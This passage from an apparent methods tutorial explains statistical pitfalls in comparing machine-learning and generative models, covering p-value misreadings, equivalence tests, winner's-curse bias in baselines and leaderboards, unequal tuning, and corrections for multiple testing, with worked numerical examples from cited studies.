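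(The sign-flip test would miss such failures too, because it assumes symmetry. Its p-value of 0.001 at least does not suggest near-certainty.)

*Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (Skat-Rørdam, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) used sign-flip tests to compare a forecasting model with random guessing at detecting stress from wristband data. The three test sets had only 8 to 11 people each, and 13 of the 16 significant results have the lowest p-value the test can give for that number of people.

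With nine drivers, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁹, or 0.004. The forecasting model reached it on both the ordinary F1 score and a lenient version that accepts detections within five minutes. The 95% interval for its lead was 0.288 to 0.361 on the ordinary score and 0.019 to 0.050 on the lenient one. The p-values are identical although the first lead is roughly ten times the second.

Skat-Rørdam and colleagues rounded every score to two decimals before testing, to keep negligible differences from becoming significant. This helps only partly, because if the model led by 0.01 for all nine drivers, the p-value would still be 0.004.

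### Three misreadings

A p-value is calculated by assuming that two models are equally good, so it cannot give the probability that they are. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that there is a 1% chance that the models are equally good. The American Statistical Association's advice on interpreting p-values, Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (2016), has six principles, all listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). One of them is that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.

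A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. *T3* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why. In its method, a language model writes practice questions, answers and summaries for a set of texts, and notes rules for doing each task well. The model then follows those rules when it summarizes new texts. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and higher is better. The paper prints p-values below 10⁻⁷ as "0**".

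| Model | Articles or stories | ROUGE-1 without T3 | With T3 | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | BBC news | 40.19 | 41.71 | +1.52 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BBC news | 39.08 | 43.54 | +4.46 | 0.0042 |
| GPT-4o | Film and TV plots | 31.14 | 28.86 | −2.28 | below 10⁻⁷ |

The largest gain has the largest p-value, and one of the two smallest p-values is for a loss. Under the unpaired t-test that Tong and colleagues describe, the first two p-values imply a standard deviation of at most 4 points for GPT-4o's scores but about 22 for Claude's on the same 386 news articles. This difference is surprising, and the tables give no standard deviations to check it against.

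In Tong and colleagues' main table, stars mark models whose scores changed significantly in either direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a star for the news articles, although its scores fell on all five metrics. Tong and colleagues cite the share of comparisons with stars, 82%, as support for their method, but that figure includes declines like this one.

The chance that a result will replicate is a separate question, which the six principles do not cover. If the true difference equals the observed one, a result with p = 0.05 has only a 50% chance of being significant at the 0.05 level in an identical second experiment. For p = 0.005, the chance is 80%. For p = 10⁻¹⁰, it is close to 100%, as long as the second experiment varies only what the first one did.

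That condition often fails. In the calculation with pairs of image models trained by the same recipe, a t-test over sampling seeds typically gave a p-value near 10⁻⁸. New images from the same two networks would almost certainly give the same ranking, but training two new networks would reverse it half the time.

### How strong the evidence can be

To calculate the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a researcher has to specify how plausible it was beforehand and how well the alternative explains the data. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the null hypothesis divided by their probability under the alternative. Multiplying the prior odds of the null hypothesis by the Bayes factor gives its odds after seeing the data.

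The Bayes factor depends on what the alternative predicts, but Sellke, Bayarri and Berger showed in 2001 how to find a lower limit from the p-value alone. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere. If it is false, small p-values are more common. A simple way to describe this is the density

f(p) = a·p^(a−1)

with a between 0 and 1. The smaller a is, the more the p-values cluster near zero. To give the alternative its best chance, we choose the a that makes the observed p-value as likely as possible, which is a = −1/ln p. The density is then 1/(−e·p·ln p), where e is about 2.718. Dividing the null hypothesis's density of 1 by this gives:

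Bayes factor ≥ −e·p·ln p

The formula applies to p-values below 1/e (about 0.37). The last two columns give the lowest probability the null hypothesis could have after the test if its probability before the test was 50% or 90%.

| p-value | Lowest Bayes factor | Greatest odds against the null | Null, starting at 50% | Null, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% | 79% |
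| 0.01 | 0.13 | 8 to 1 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 53 to 1 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 67 million to 1 | 0.0000015% | 0.000014% |

A result that just reaches the 0.05 level is therefore weak evidence, even on the most favorable reading. If only one in ten new training tricks works, a trick with such a result still has at least a 79% chance of not working.

The evidence can be much weaker than the bound, especially in large samples. Suppose that real differences are typically about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, and that a test on 100,000 items gives t = 2 (p = 0.046). The observed lead is only 0.006 standard deviations. If we model real differences as a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the Bayes factor is 4.3 in favor of the null hypothesis. A lead that small is easier to explain as chance than as a typical improvement, although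 the t-test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Statisticians call this disagreement Lindley's paradox.

### What a tiny p-value settles

A p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ leaves little doubt that the difference is real, or about its direction, provided that the test's assumptions hold. In the example with 100,000 items and a lead of 0.02 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.014 to 0.026, so the new model is ahead even at the lower end.

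The direction of the difference can be all a user needs to know. If two models cost the same and have no other important differences, it makes sense to choose the one that does slightly better. A company that serves millions of people may also value an improvement too small for any one person to notice.

A very small p-value can also stay small despite moderate errors in the analysis. If the standard error in the example should have been twice as large, t would fall from 6.32 to 3.16 and the p-value would still be 0.0016. The same correction would turn a p-value of 0.03 into 0.28. But larger errors can still matter, because the p-value's exponent is very sensitive to the standard error. If the standard error should have been three times as large, as can happen when an analysis treats related questions as independent, the p-value would be 0.035.

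### A smallest difference that matters

Giles passes on three suggestions for large samples from the earlier version of *Too Big to Fail*: presenting effect sizes, reporting confidence intervals, and using suitable charts. For a comparison of generative models, the effect size should be in the metric's own units, such as percentage points of accuracy. The confidence interval shows which differences are compatible with the data. A reader still needs to know how large a difference has to be to matter.

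To judge whether a difference is large enough to matter, researchers can name a smallest difference of interest before they see the scores. It might be the smallest gain that users notice, or the smallest that would justify a model's extra running costs. If they choose it afterwards, the observed lead can influence their choice.

In *HistGramBench*, Tran, He and colleagues (2026) fixed such a threshold in advance. They asked six inexpensive models to redraw 2,507 diagrams from old mathematics books as code, and scored the share of each diagram's features that a model reproduced. Average scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.589. To allow for similarities between diagrams from the same source, they averaged the scores within each of 87 groups of related works and ran paired t-tests on the group averages.

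Of the 15 pairs of models, 14 differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests. Only eight differed by more than the preregistered threshold of 0.140. The top two models, for example, scored 0.589 and 0.524, a lead of 0.065. (The count of eight uses the observed differences. To show that a true difference exceeds the threshold, the whole confidence interval has to lie beyond it.)

The threshold of 0.140 comes from this formula:

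threshold = (2.05 + 0.85) × 0.499 × √((1 + 7.3 × 0.184)/250)

The original plan was for 250 diagrams in 30 groups. The first bracket adds the t-values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The standard deviation of the difference between two models was 0.499 in a pilot. The square root allows for similarity within groups. The result is the smallest difference that the planned study would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

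Tran and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit their results. But the threshold reflects the size of the planned study, not the needs of the historians and librarians who might use the drawings. With the other values unchanged, the same formula would have given a threshold of 0.198 for a plan of 125 diagrams, even though a difference does not become less important when a study uses fewer diagrams.

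### Testing for equivalence

Researchers sometimes want to show that two models perform alike, for instance because one is cheaper. A large p-value from an ordinary t-test is not enough to show this, as Wasserstein (2019) warns in a follow-up to the 2016 statement. There may be too little data, or too much noise, to reveal a difference.

Paul and colleagues use the sign "≈" for pairs of programming models whose scores did not differ significantly. On RoBERTa, a measure that uses a language model to score similarity of meaning, they report that Codex ≈ Llama 2 and that Codex is significantly better than Falcon. But Codex leads Llama 2 by 0.016 and Falcon by only 0.007. The published t-value for Codex and Llama 2 implies a 95% interval for the lead from −0.012 to 0.044. Codex's lead over Llama 2 could therefore be nearly as large as Gemini Pro's 0.049 lead over Codex, which they treat as real.

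An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is small, rather than evidence that it exists. The researcher chooses a margin, δ, and runs one-sided tests of two null hypotheses: that the true difference is at least δ, and that it is at most −δ. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that the true difference lies between −δ and δ. If each test uses the 0.025 level, both are rejected exactly when the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that range.

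An equivalence test and an ordinary t-test can give any combination of results. The examples below use a margin of 1 percentage point of accuracy.

| Lead and 95% interval, in points | p-value for no difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.00009 | A real lead, too small to matter |
| 3.0 (2.0 to 4.0) | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | A real lead that matters |
| 1.5 (0.3 to 2.7) | 0.014 | A real lead that may or may not matter |
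| 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 0.58 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 0.2 (−4.0 to 4.4) | 0.93 | The data do not settle the question |

The last row has the largest p-value but does not support equivalence, because its interval extends well beyond the margin on both sides. The lead of 0.02 standard deviations over 100,000 items resembles the result in the first row. With a margin of 0.05 standard deviations, the two models would be equivalent, even though the p-value from the test of no difference is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

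Showing that two models are equivalent within a narrow margin takes a lot of data. Suppose that two models are equally accurate and that the difference between their scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is typical for models near 50% accuracy. A researcher needs about 26,000 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within 1 point of each other. With 500 questions, the narrowest margin that gives the same chance is about 7 points.

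Tran and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether models draw better when they also receive the text printed around a diagram. Averaged over the six models, the text raised the score by 0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.040. The p-value for no effect is about 0.24, which on its own would show little. But the interval lies well inside the equivalence margin of ±0.140 and would still fit inside one just above 0.04, so the conclusion of equivalence does not depend on the original margin being so wide.

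The equivalence applies to the average of the six models, not to each one. One model's score rose by 0.104, another's rose by 0.069, and a third's fell by 0.079, all significant changes. The surrounding text may not have caused them, because the same three models also changed significantly, by 0.134, 0.105 and −0.095, on 969 diagrams that had no surrounding text. For those diagrams, only an empty heading was added to the prompt. Each model had answered only once per condition, so Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the heading or ordinary variation between answers caused the changes.

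## Choosing the best baseline after seeing the scores

To test a new model against the best baseline, researchers pick the baseline with the highest observed score. Each score is the model's true mean plus a random error. The highest of several scores tends to have a positive error, so it is usually higher than that baseline's true mean. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

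Suppose that several models are equally good, and that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. On average, the highest score exceeds the true mean by this much:

| Number of models | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstatement, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

On a test of 500 questions that every model gets right half the time, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of five models would look 2.6 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 20 would look 4.2 points better.

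The overstatement is smaller when the models answer the same questions, because a set that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. If the scores of every pair of models have correlation ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the score of the best of five models would be 1.8 points too high instead of 2.6.

Real differences between models also reduce the overstatement. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. When the true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won and its score was less than 0.01 points too high.

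For cases in between, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula. If the true means have standard deviation s, each score has an independent error with standard error e, and κ is the figure from the table, then:

overstatement = κe²/√(s² + e²)

Suppose 20 models are compared, and the standard deviation of their true means equals the standard error of each score. On average, the best score is then 1.32 standard errors above that model's true mean, which is itself 1.32 standard errors above the average model's. Half of the model's apparent advantage is therefore real.

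Repeated selection on a small test inflates the winning score further. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions, keeping the best of four rewrites whenever it scores higher than the current version. When the models reused the same 16 questions in every round, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

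### Luck on both sides of the comparison

Choosing the highest-scoring baseline makes a test harder for the new model to pass, but researchers often also choose the highest-scoring of many versions of their own model, which makes it easier. If 20 versions and five baselines are all equally good, luck raises the best version's score by an average of 1.87 standard errors and the best baseline's by 1.16, so the new model leads by about 0.7 standard errors on average.

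We calculated how often choosing the baseline this way would produce a false positive in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. We assumed that all the models are equally good, that the errors in their scores are independent and of known size, and that the test allows for the error in both scores.

| Comparison | Average lead of the new model, in standard errors | New model ranks first | New model wins significantly |
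|---|---|---|---|
| One version, one baseline | 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| One version, best of 5 baselines | −1.16 | 17% | 0.04% |
| Best of 20 versions, one baseline | 1.87 | 95% | 21% |
| Best of 20 versions, best of 5 baselines | 0.70 | 80% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the new model's score is bold in four out of five tables but rarely has a significance star. The highest of many scores varies less than a single score, so a very large gap between two such scores is unusual. A test that treats the best baseline's score as a fixed number lacks this protection, and its rate of false wins rises from 0.8% to about 7%. The risk is greatest in the third row, where researchers compare the best of many versions of their own model with a single baseline.

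Choosing the luckiest baseline also hides real improvements. If a new model has an 80% chance of significantly beating any given one of five baselines, its chance of significantly beating the highest-scoring one is only about 50%.

Readers seldom know how many versions the authors tried. One rare count comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high. The versions surely differed, however, and Singh and colleagues did not have their scores.

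In a small experiment, two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

### Fresh data and fresh runs

Researchers can avoid selection bias by picking the best version and the best baseline on one set of questions, then scoring both on new questions. The errors in the new scores are then independent of the choice, so the average bias is zero and an ordinary paired t-test is valid for the two chosen models.

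Machine-learning researchers usually choose models using a validation set and compute the final scores on a separate test set. This works only if the test set plays no part in the choice. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, cite a survey of recommender-system papers in which 37% tuned their models directly on the test set.

The new set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that measuring gains on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

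Testing on new questions does not remove the effect of luck in training, so a claim about the training method also needs new training runs. In an early example, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) tried up to 100 random settings for each type of text generator, then retrained with the best setting seven times and reported the mean and standard deviation. It noted that the best result in a search usually came from a lucky seed.

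For example, the best of ten runs of the stock forecaster VTA had a mean squared error 1.3 standard deviations below the ten-run average, not far from the 1.54 expected for the best of ten.

### A different best baseline for each metric

When a table has several metrics, the best baseline can change from column to column, as it did for the image-steering method DTO. The p-values in one row then come from comparing different pairs of models.

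Combining the best baseline score on each metric creates a composite that doesn't correspond to any real model. With five equally good baselines and independent errors, this composite looks 1.16 standard errors too good on every metric. Researchers could instead pick the one baseline with the best average across the metrics. With five metrics, the standard error of that average is smaller by a factor of √5, so the chosen baseline would look only about 0.52 standard errors too good on each metric.

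Testing against a composite of the best baseline scores on each metric is still defensible, since it is hard on the new model and shows whether a specialized rival does better on some metric. Choosing the best version of the new model for each metric is not defensible. Reporting one version for image quality and another for diversity exaggerates the model's performance on both, and a user cannot get both scores from either version.

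### Scores copied from earlier papers

Many authors copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the baselines. A copied score may be better than the baseline's typical score, because the earlier authors may have published their best run. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, warned that authors often report the best FID they obtained, which lets them improve a score just by trying more seeds.

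A copied score may also be too poor, because the earlier authors had little reason to tune a baseline carefully. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) reports an extreme case for networks that predict physical simulations. The models behind the original scores had received little tuning. After twelve hours of tuning per dataset, one of them had a lower error than both published neural-operator baselines on 15 of 17 tasks, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. Copying baseline scores carries the same risk in papers on generative models, although these networks are not generative.

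Copied scores usually lack the per-item results needed for a paired test, and often lack any measure of spread. Benigni and colleagues re-ran four diffusion-based recommenders whose original papers gave a single value for each score, and found that one model's scores varied by up to 18% between runs.

### Unequal tuning

Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. The more combinations they try, the better the best one tends to be. If the true scores of different combinations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of 100 combinations is 2.51s above the average and the best of five is 1.16s above it. A method tuned with 100 combinations would therefore score about 1.35s higher than an equally good method tuned with five.

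A lead that comes from tuning, unlike one that comes from luck, persists on fresh data and in fresh runs because the better settings produce better networks. A t-test can correctly show that the new model's networks are better, but not whether the method or the tuning made them better.

Lucic and colleagues examined this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Researchers had proposed many GAN variants, claiming that each improved on earlier ones. Lucic and colleagues compared seven of them on four image datasets, using the same basic architecture and 100 random hyperparameter settings for each. They then retrained each variant 50 times with its best setting and different seeds.

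No variant had the best average FID on every dataset. WGAN GP had the best on celebrity photographs, 30.0, but the worst of the seven on handwritten digits, 20.3. A poor variant with a large tuning budget could beat a good variant with a small one. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. Their results only partly support this, since average FIDs on the celebrity photographs ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, with standard deviations of about 1 to 4. Their results better support their other conclusion, that no variant consistently beat one of the original GANs from 2014.

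Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2024) later found similar problems in models that generate artificial tables of data, such as customer records. In *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models*, they compared five of these models on 16 datasets, split each dataset three ways, and tried up to 300 settings per split. Tuning substantially improved most of the models. The diffusion models generally performed best, but their lead was not significant when every model had the same total computing budget. A simpler model used less memory, so a processor could run ten trials of it at once but only four of one of the diffusion models. Whether models are tuned equally can therefore depend on whether researchers count trials or computing time.

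*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting a language model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. But tuning only AdamW's learning rate could make it up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest model tested. Giving every method the same settings would not have been fair either, because the best value of weight decay, a common hyperparameter, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an alternative called Lion.

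Benigni and colleagues compared four diffusion recommenders with 18 older methods, trying up to 50 settings for each older method. In every case, at least one older method did as well or better. This result is open to the winner's curse, because if all 19 methods were equally good, the best of the 18 older ones would beat the new model 18 times out of 19. But simple methods won in several of the comparisons, and the original papers had claimed clear improvements. Benigni and colleagues did not retune the diffusion models, so the results undermine the original claims without showing that such models cannot do better.

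Some authors now tune every baseline themselves. *Variational Flow Maps* (2026), which introduces a fast method for tasks such as restoring damaged images, searched for the best hyperparameters for every baseline, task and underlying model. This is the right approach as long as the final scores come from data that the search did not use.

### Correcting the top score on a leaderboard

Leaderboards for language models rank dozens or hundreds of entries, so the winner's curse can be large. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the scores on individual tasks, using a variant of the bootstrap. For a benchmark with N tasks, the method is:

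1. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down, and keep every model's scores on those tasks.
2. Rank the models by their average scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's average on the drawn tasks and subtract the same model's average on all N tasks.
4. Repeat the first three steps 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the result by √(m/N), and subtract it from the top score on the real leaderboard.

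Step 3 treats scores on the full benchmark as the true scores and measures how much the score of a winner chosen on a sample overstates its true score. Step 5 is necessary because a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark. With 500 tasks, m is 268 and the multiplier is 0.73.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks. But two equally good models usually score slightly differently on the real benchmark, and the ordinary bootstrap treats this chance gap as real. The higher-scoring model then wins too many of the resamples, which distorts the estimate. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so small gaps matter less and near-equal models swap ranks more often.

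Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The first-place score fell by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks. The last column below shows how many models the method could not clearly separate from the leader.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
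| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two largest adjustments are for the benchmarks with 50 tasks. When models are closely matched, the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

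To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It can also overcorrect. In the example with true success rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.18 points, although the real overstatement was less than 0.01.

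During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points, the estimated overstatement in the leaders' scores in early 2026. Xu and colleagues argue that a new record should require a lead larger than that. This is a useful warning but not a significance test. The old record was probably too high as well, so some of the overstatement cancels when we subtract one record from the other. A paired test on the tasks would test the difference directly, but it would still need fresh tasks to account for the selection.

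The correction covers only the choice of tasks. It treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it excludes the variation from generating new ones. It also cannot account for model versions that a company tested privately and never submitted.

### How often claims of a better model may be wrong

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The papers covered classification (such as detecting disease in a scan) and segmentation (outlining an organ or tumor). Over 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used significance tests.

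For 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers, the published results were detailed enough to estimate the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better. Christodoulou and colleagues call this the probability of a false claim. For segmentation, the formula is:

probability = T(√n × (x̄₂ − x̄₁)/√(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂))

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average scores of the first- and second-ranked methods, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, r is the correlation between their scores, and n is the number of test images. T gives the probability that a value from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom is below the number in brackets. The result equals the one-sided p-value of a paired t-test. Christodoulou and colleagues can read it as the probability of a false claim because their Bayesian analysis starts with no preference for either method.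 A reader who expects most new methods to bring little improvement would put the probability higher.

The papers rarely gave r, so Christodoulou and colleagues assumed a value of 0.67, the median from a public segmentation contest. They also had to estimate many of the standard deviations. For classification, they needed the share of images that both methods classify correctly, and took it from their own experiments with five networks on 12 tasks, where the median was also 0.67.

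The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The 86% is the share of classification papers whose published results leave substantial doubt about their claims, not the share whose claims are false.

The main reason is that the leads are small for the size of the test sets. The median lead in accuracy was one percentage point, and the median classification test set had 500 images. Suppose two methods have accuracies of 80% and 79% on 500 images, and both are right on the same 67% of them. Then only the first method is right on 13% of the images, and only the second is right on 12%. The standard error of the lead is 2.2 points, and the probability of a false claim is about 33%.

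The same arithmetic applies to generative models when the metric is an average over items. If two language models score 80% and 79% on 500 questions, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.5, which Wang found to be typical, the probability is still 29%. The percentages of papers that make doubtful claims can't be applied to text or image generation, because they depend on the test sets and leads that are common in medical imaging.

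The method does not apply directly to set-level metrics such as FID. A similar calculation over sets of generated images could give a false-claim probability near zero even when the lead comes from a lucky training run or a poorly tuned baseline. The medical figures also omit these sources of error. If researchers also chose the best of many versions on the test set, the estimate could understate the true probability of a false claim.

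## Running many tests: error rates and corrections

A researcher who does not want to pick a best baseline can test the new model against every baseline on every metric. With ten metrics and four baselines, that takes 40 tests. If all the models are equally good, each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the researcher should expect two of them. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one is:

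1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

The same calculation gives the following for other numbers of tests. The last column is the Bonferroni threshold, which the section explains below.

| Tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 19% | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 34% | 0.00625 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 71% | 0.0021 |
| 40 | 2 | 87% | 0.00125 |
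| 96 | 4.8 | 99% | 0.00052 |

Tests in a results table are rarely independent, because they share the new model's outputs and many metrics measure similar things. If every pair of the 40 test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 57%. The expected number would still be two, but false positives would tend to occur together, so most tables would have none or one and a few would have many.

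### Two error rates

A family is the set of tests over which a researcher controls errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, an article on clinical trials that compare several treatments, describes strong control of this rate as one of the strictest standards. Under strong control, the rate stays below the chosen level whichever null hypotheses are true. Weak control guarantees this only when all of them are true, so it is of little use to someone who expects a new model to do better on only some metrics.

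The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no rejections. If a table marks 20 differences as significant and one is a false rejection, the table contains a family-wise error, but only 5% of its rejections are false. When every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the false discovery rate is lower, so procedures that control only this rate can reject more hypotheses.

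Suppose that ten of the 40 differences are real and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level. Without correction, the researcher finds an average of eight real differences and 1.5 false ones, so about 16% of the significant results are false.

### Bonferroni and Holm

Comparing a new model with one baseline on eight metrics might give p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.045 and 0.2. Seven are below 0.05.

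The Bonferroni procedure divides the significance level α by the number of tests m and rejects every null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/m. Here the threshold is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and two metrics pass. Each true null hypothesis has at most an α/m chance of being rejected, and there are at most m of them, so the expected number of false rejections is at most α. The probability of at least one false rejection cannot exceed the expected number, so it is also at most α. This guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests, because the argument does not require independence.

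Software often multiplies the p-values by m instead of dividing α. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) does this for ten patient characteristics in a cancer drug trial and deliberately does not cap the results at 1, so a p-value of 0.35 becomes 3.5. This is the number of p-values of 0.35 or less to expect from ten true null hypotheses, not a probability.

Sture Holm published an improved version in 1979:

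1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject all the null hypotheses before it.

In the example, 0.0004 and 0.003 pass as before. The third p-value, 0.008, is above the Bonferroni threshold but below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so it passes too. The fourth, 0.012, is above 0.05/5, or 0.01, so the procedure stops with three rejections.

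Holm's procedure controls the familywise error rate even though its thresholds rise. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects a true one, it has already rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones, so its threshold is at most α/m₀. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, and by the Bonferroni argument the chance of that is at most α. Holm's procedure is valid under any dependence between the tests and rejects everything that Bonferroni's does, so Bonferroni's only statistical advantage is its simplicity.

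The choice between the Bonferroni and Holm corrections can matter in small families of tests. After allowing for a baseline with only one run, the three p-values for the safety filter *RealGuard* are between 0.016 and 0.024. The largest is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167, but all three are significant under Holm.

### Benjamini and Hochberg

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995, along with a procedure to control it:

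1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i whose p-value is at most i × α/m.
3. Reject that null hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value.

The table applies all three procedures to the eight metrics. Bold thresholds mark rejections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | **0.00625** | **0.00625** | **0.00625** |
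| 2 | 0.003 | **0.00625** | **0.00714** | **0.0125** |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | **0.00833** | **0.01875** |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.01 | **0.025** |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | **0.03125** |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | **0.0375** |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.00625 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Benjamini–Hochberg rejects six null hypotheses, and the seventh p-value exceeds its threshold by 0.00125. The procedure finds the largest rank whose p-value meets its threshold and rejects every hypothesis up to that rank, so a p-value can miss its own threshold and still lead to a rejection. If the eighth p-value had been 0.048 instead of 0.2, the procedure would have rejected all eight hypotheses, including the seventh.

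The original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence, which covers one-sided tests on normally distributed scores with positive correlations. Their proof generally doesn't cover two-sided tests, although simulations suggest that the error rate seldom rises much above its target. For arbitrary dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.72 for eight tests. Only two of the eight metrics then pass, fewer than with Holm's procedure.

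A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many families of tests, so it does not mean that each of the six rejections has a 5% chance of being false. The metric with p = 0.03 is much more likely to be a false discovery than the one with p = 0.0004.

Easy wins can also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose the researcher adds an outdated baseline to the table, and the new model beats it on all eight metrics with p-values below 0.0001. With 16 tests, the old p-value of 0.045 moves from rank 7 to rank 15, where the threshold is 15 × 0.05/16, or 0.0469. That comparison is now significant, although its data haven't changed. Bonferroni still rejects two of the original eight hypotheses, and Holm still rejects three. Readers of a table corrected with Benjamini–Hochberg should therefore check whether the family includes comparisons whose outcome nobody doubted.

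### One model against several baselines

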